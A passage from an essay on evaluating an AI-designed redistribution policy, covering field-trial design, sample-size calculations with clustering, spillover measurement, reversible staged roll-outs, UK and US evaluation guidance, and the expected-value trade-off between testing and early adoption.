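A field trial can show whether an AI-designed policy still works with ordinary staff, late records and people who did not volunteer for an experiment. Ideally, researchers choose neighbourhoods at random from the whole country, but if that is impractical, they can choose typical ones. When one African government had money to pilot a Teaching at the Right Level programme in only one district, Innovations for Poverty Action and the ministry used national records to find education zones whose schools were close to the country's average.

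The agency that would run the national policy should deliver the trial. The Kenyan contract-teacher experiment gave the same programme to a charity and a ministry, and showed how much can depend on who delivers it. To avoid hiring an unusually good team, Innovations for Poverty Action suggests that the agency identify everyone it would accept under its normal hiring process, then pick staff from that pool at random.

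#### How many neighbourhoods?

The number of places depends on the smallest effect that matters. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting it with a 5 percent significance level. If people were independent of each other, each arm of the trial would need:

people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the effect in SD, 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and 0.84 gives the 80 percent chance. But neighbours share employers, shops and local officials, so their outcomes resemble each other and each extra neighbour adds less information. The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. With m people surveyed in each neighbourhood, the sample has to grow by a factor of:

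design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

For m = 50 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9.

| Effect to detect | People per arm if independent | People per arm with clustering | Neighbourhoods per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 SD | 174 | 1,030 | 21 |
| 0.2 SD | 392 | 2,320 | 47 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 9,260 | 185 |

Detecting an effect one-third as large requires nine times the sample. Surveying more people in each neighbourhood barely reduces the number of neighbourhoods needed. With 100 people per neighbourhood instead of 50, the trial would still need about 171 neighbourhoods per arm to detect an effect of 0.1 SD, and it would require nearly twice as many interviews.

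Each local fund contains 50 households earning £15,000 or less. Suppose their yearly spending has an SD of £4,000, and the households spend their whole payout. If every income group stays in the fund, these households gain an average of about £2,400 a year compared with the accounts, or 0.6 SD, and about six neighbourhoods per arm would seem to be enough. If the two richest groups leave, the average gain falls to £400, or 0.1 SD, and the trial needs about 185 neighbourhoods per arm. A government that skipped the harder game could easily run a trial far too small to detect the effect it was likely to get.

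Under Option C, the trial could include a third arm in which the researchers supervise delivery closely. If the fund works only in that arm, the problem is probably the agency's delivery, and better training may help. If the fund fails under both kinds of delivery, the rule itself is a more likely cause. Detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between the two kinds of delivery would take another 185 neighbourhoods.

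The project should stop if the agency's own version costs more than it returns, or if the trial rules out the £400 gain in the written claim. An unclear result from a small trial is a reason to collect more data, not to go ahead.

### 6. Areas with different shares of people covered

The field trial could still miss effects that reach both members and non-members. Suppose the fund raises members' spending by £400, but landlords raise rents in response to the extra demand. If every neighbourhood in a town has a fund, rents rise by 3 percent, and a household paying £5,000 a year in rent loses £150 of its gain. If only a quarter of neighbourhoods have one, rents rise by perhaps 0.75 percent, and the household loses about £38. Members therefore end up about £362 better off with a quarter of the town covered and £250 better off with all of it covered. Comparing members with non-members in the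 same town would show a £400 gain in both cases, because both groups pay the higher rent.

To find the real figure, researchers can randomly vary the share of each town covered by a fund, as the French job-counselling trial did with jobseekers, and keep some towns with none. They should track rents, food prices, wages, removals and the health of children in families outside the fund. Innovations for Poverty Action notes that this two-stage design needs a larger sample and more money. When researchers need only the total effect, it suggests the cheaper option of assigning whole villages or markets to the policy or the comparison group. That would show whether a fully covered town does better, but not how the effect changes as coverage grows.

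Towns, not households, are the units that matter here. A study with thousands of households in six towns would reveal very little about rents.

Any local experiment will miss some effects, because many of the taxpayers who fund the government's matching money live outside the trial towns and some prices are set nationally. Economists would have to estimate those effects with a model and publish its assumptions. The project should stop if members' gains disappear as coverage approaches 100 percent, if losses to outsiders cancel them, or if the fund seriously harms a group that can't protect itself, such as the Philippine children whose growth suffered.

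### 7. A staged roll-out that can be reversed

Some failures take years to appear, such as people working less or inspectors losing interest. A government can rarely start a policy everywhere at once, and it can learn from the staggered start. When Mexico introduced Progresa in the late 1990s, paying poor families whose children attended school and clinics, it couldn't reach every village immediately. Of 506 villages, 320 were randomly chosen to join first, and the other 186 waited about a year and a half. Researchers could measure the programme's effects as it expanded by comparing the two groups.

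*Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* requires researchers to rigorously evaluate the scale-up itself, even if a programme did well in earlier trials. Prevention researchers used to assume that such a programme would work at scale if staff followed the plan, but several disappointments led to the stricter requirement. The evaluation should preferably be a randomized trial, a comparison of outcomes over time in places with and without the programme, or a comparison of people just above and just below an eligibility limit.

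For the local funds, the agency could add a random tenth of neighbourhoods each year and measure spending, hours worked, hidden income and departures. It should also record the costs of software, staff, audits and appeals separately. Software will probably become cheaper per household as the programme grows, while audits may become more expensive as the easy cases run out. The agency also needs a simple early warning measure, like time on the software in the Indian schools, and the share of households that pay in at least half of their limit would be a good one.

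The law has to make the policy reversible from the beginning. The Kenyan government found it hard to end contracts once 18,000 teachers had them. A law could give the funds an expiry date, guarantee members the money they are owed, and state in advance which results would halt the expansion.

People may respond differently to a policy they expect to end. GiveDirectly is running a trial in Kenya that promises monthly payments for 12 years in some villages and for two years in others. After two years, both groups had received the same amount, but people with the longer promise had started more businesses. A test should therefore guarantee the policy for a long period in some neighbourhoods, even if the national law is temporary.

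The agency should pause the expansion if the benefit-cost ratio falls below 1, or if contributions drop for two years in a row. If it can't fix the problem in the neighbourhoods that already have a fund, it should close the programme.

### What official guidance covers

British officials already have instructions for evaluating both policies and AI. HM Treasury's *The Magenta Book*, the UK government's central guidance on evaluation, has supporting documents that include one on AI and another called *Test and Learn*. Under the 2026 revision, evaluations should be transparent by default, according to the UK government (2026). Officials should register evaluation plans in advance if the project is large enough to justify it, for example on the government's public registry. The section on value for money has also been rewritten, according to the Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation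 as Magenta Book is updated* (2026).

Frontier Economics' *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) gives four hypothetical examples of AI systems, which assess grant applications, analyse large amounts of information for civil servants, answer citizens' questions and support patients with a chronic disease. The UK government's updated version tells officials to consider evaluation as early as possible in the design, which fits Option C thinking. The College of Policing's *Impact evaluation* gives police similar advice and describes a randomized trial as the most robust way to measure what an AI tool achieves. In the United States, a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI systems before use, monitor them and give people a way to appeal.

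All of this concerns AI that does a job for officials or the public, but with a rule like HCRM, the AI does its work before the policy begins. The guidance on AI would clearly apply if a network calculated the payouts every year. If officials used a written formula instead, they might regard it as an ordinary policy, and nobody would be obliged to examine the simulated players or the search that produced it, though the general rules on evaluation would still call for a trial. A government could close the gap by requiring officials to disclose when an AI system designed a policy and to publish the results of the harder game and the search for loopholes.

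### The cost of waiting

Governments adopted most existing taxes and benefits without anything like seven tests. *Increasing the scale and adoption of population health interventions* describes scaling up as frequent and often based on imperfect evidence. It would be odd to demand near-certainty about a new rule while keeping an old one that nobody has evaluated. Waiting can also hurt people. If the local funds would raise poor families' spending, each year of testing costs those families money.

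A policy may also get only one chance to be scaled up. Policymakers' accounts in *Scaling up population health interventions from decision to sustainability* suggest that opportunities to expand a programme are often brief and hard to predict. Officials hurry to act in time and may put speed ahead of evidence.

How much weight these points deserve depends on how likely the policy is to work and how easily a government can undo it. Suppose a policy would bring £1 billion a year if it works and lose £500 million a year if it doesn't, and would otherwise last for 20 years. Accurate testing takes four years. With p as the chance that the policy works, the expected results in billions of pounds are:

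- test first, and adopt only a policy that works: 16 × p
- adopt now and never check: 20 × p − 10 × (1 − p)
- adopt now, and repeal after four years if it fails: 20 × p − 2 × (1 − p)

Adopting the policy without testing it is better than testing first only if p is above about 71 percent. If the government can recognize failure and repeal the policy, that threshold falls to one in three. These figures leave out the cost of the tests and assume the tests are accurate, but they show why a government can act quickly on a promising policy that is easy to reverse.

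The case for adopting an AI-designed redistribution rule quickly is weak. The record of new ideas suggests that its chance of working is well below one in three. The government would also have to notice that the rule had failed before repealing it, which is hard without a comparison group, as the migration loans in Bangladesh showed.

Existing policies also have an advantage over a new rule because people have lived under them for years, so officials know many of their loopholes and roughly how much money they raise. A government should therefore compare the new rule with the current policy rather than with a perfect one. It should also test the current policy where it can, because years of use don't prove that a policy is good. If the current policy is doing serious harm, a modest improvement that officials can reverse may be worth adopting on less evidence.

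Much of the delay is also avoidable. The replication, the harder game, the search for loopholes and the legal review could probably fit into a year or two. A government could complete them before any political opportunity arises, so that a tested rule is ready when one does. It could then combine the field trial, the measurement of spillovers and the first stage of the roll-out by starting some towns earlier than others. Even an emergency can leave time for an experiment, as when Angrist and colleagues ran their first phone-tutoring trial while schools were still closed.
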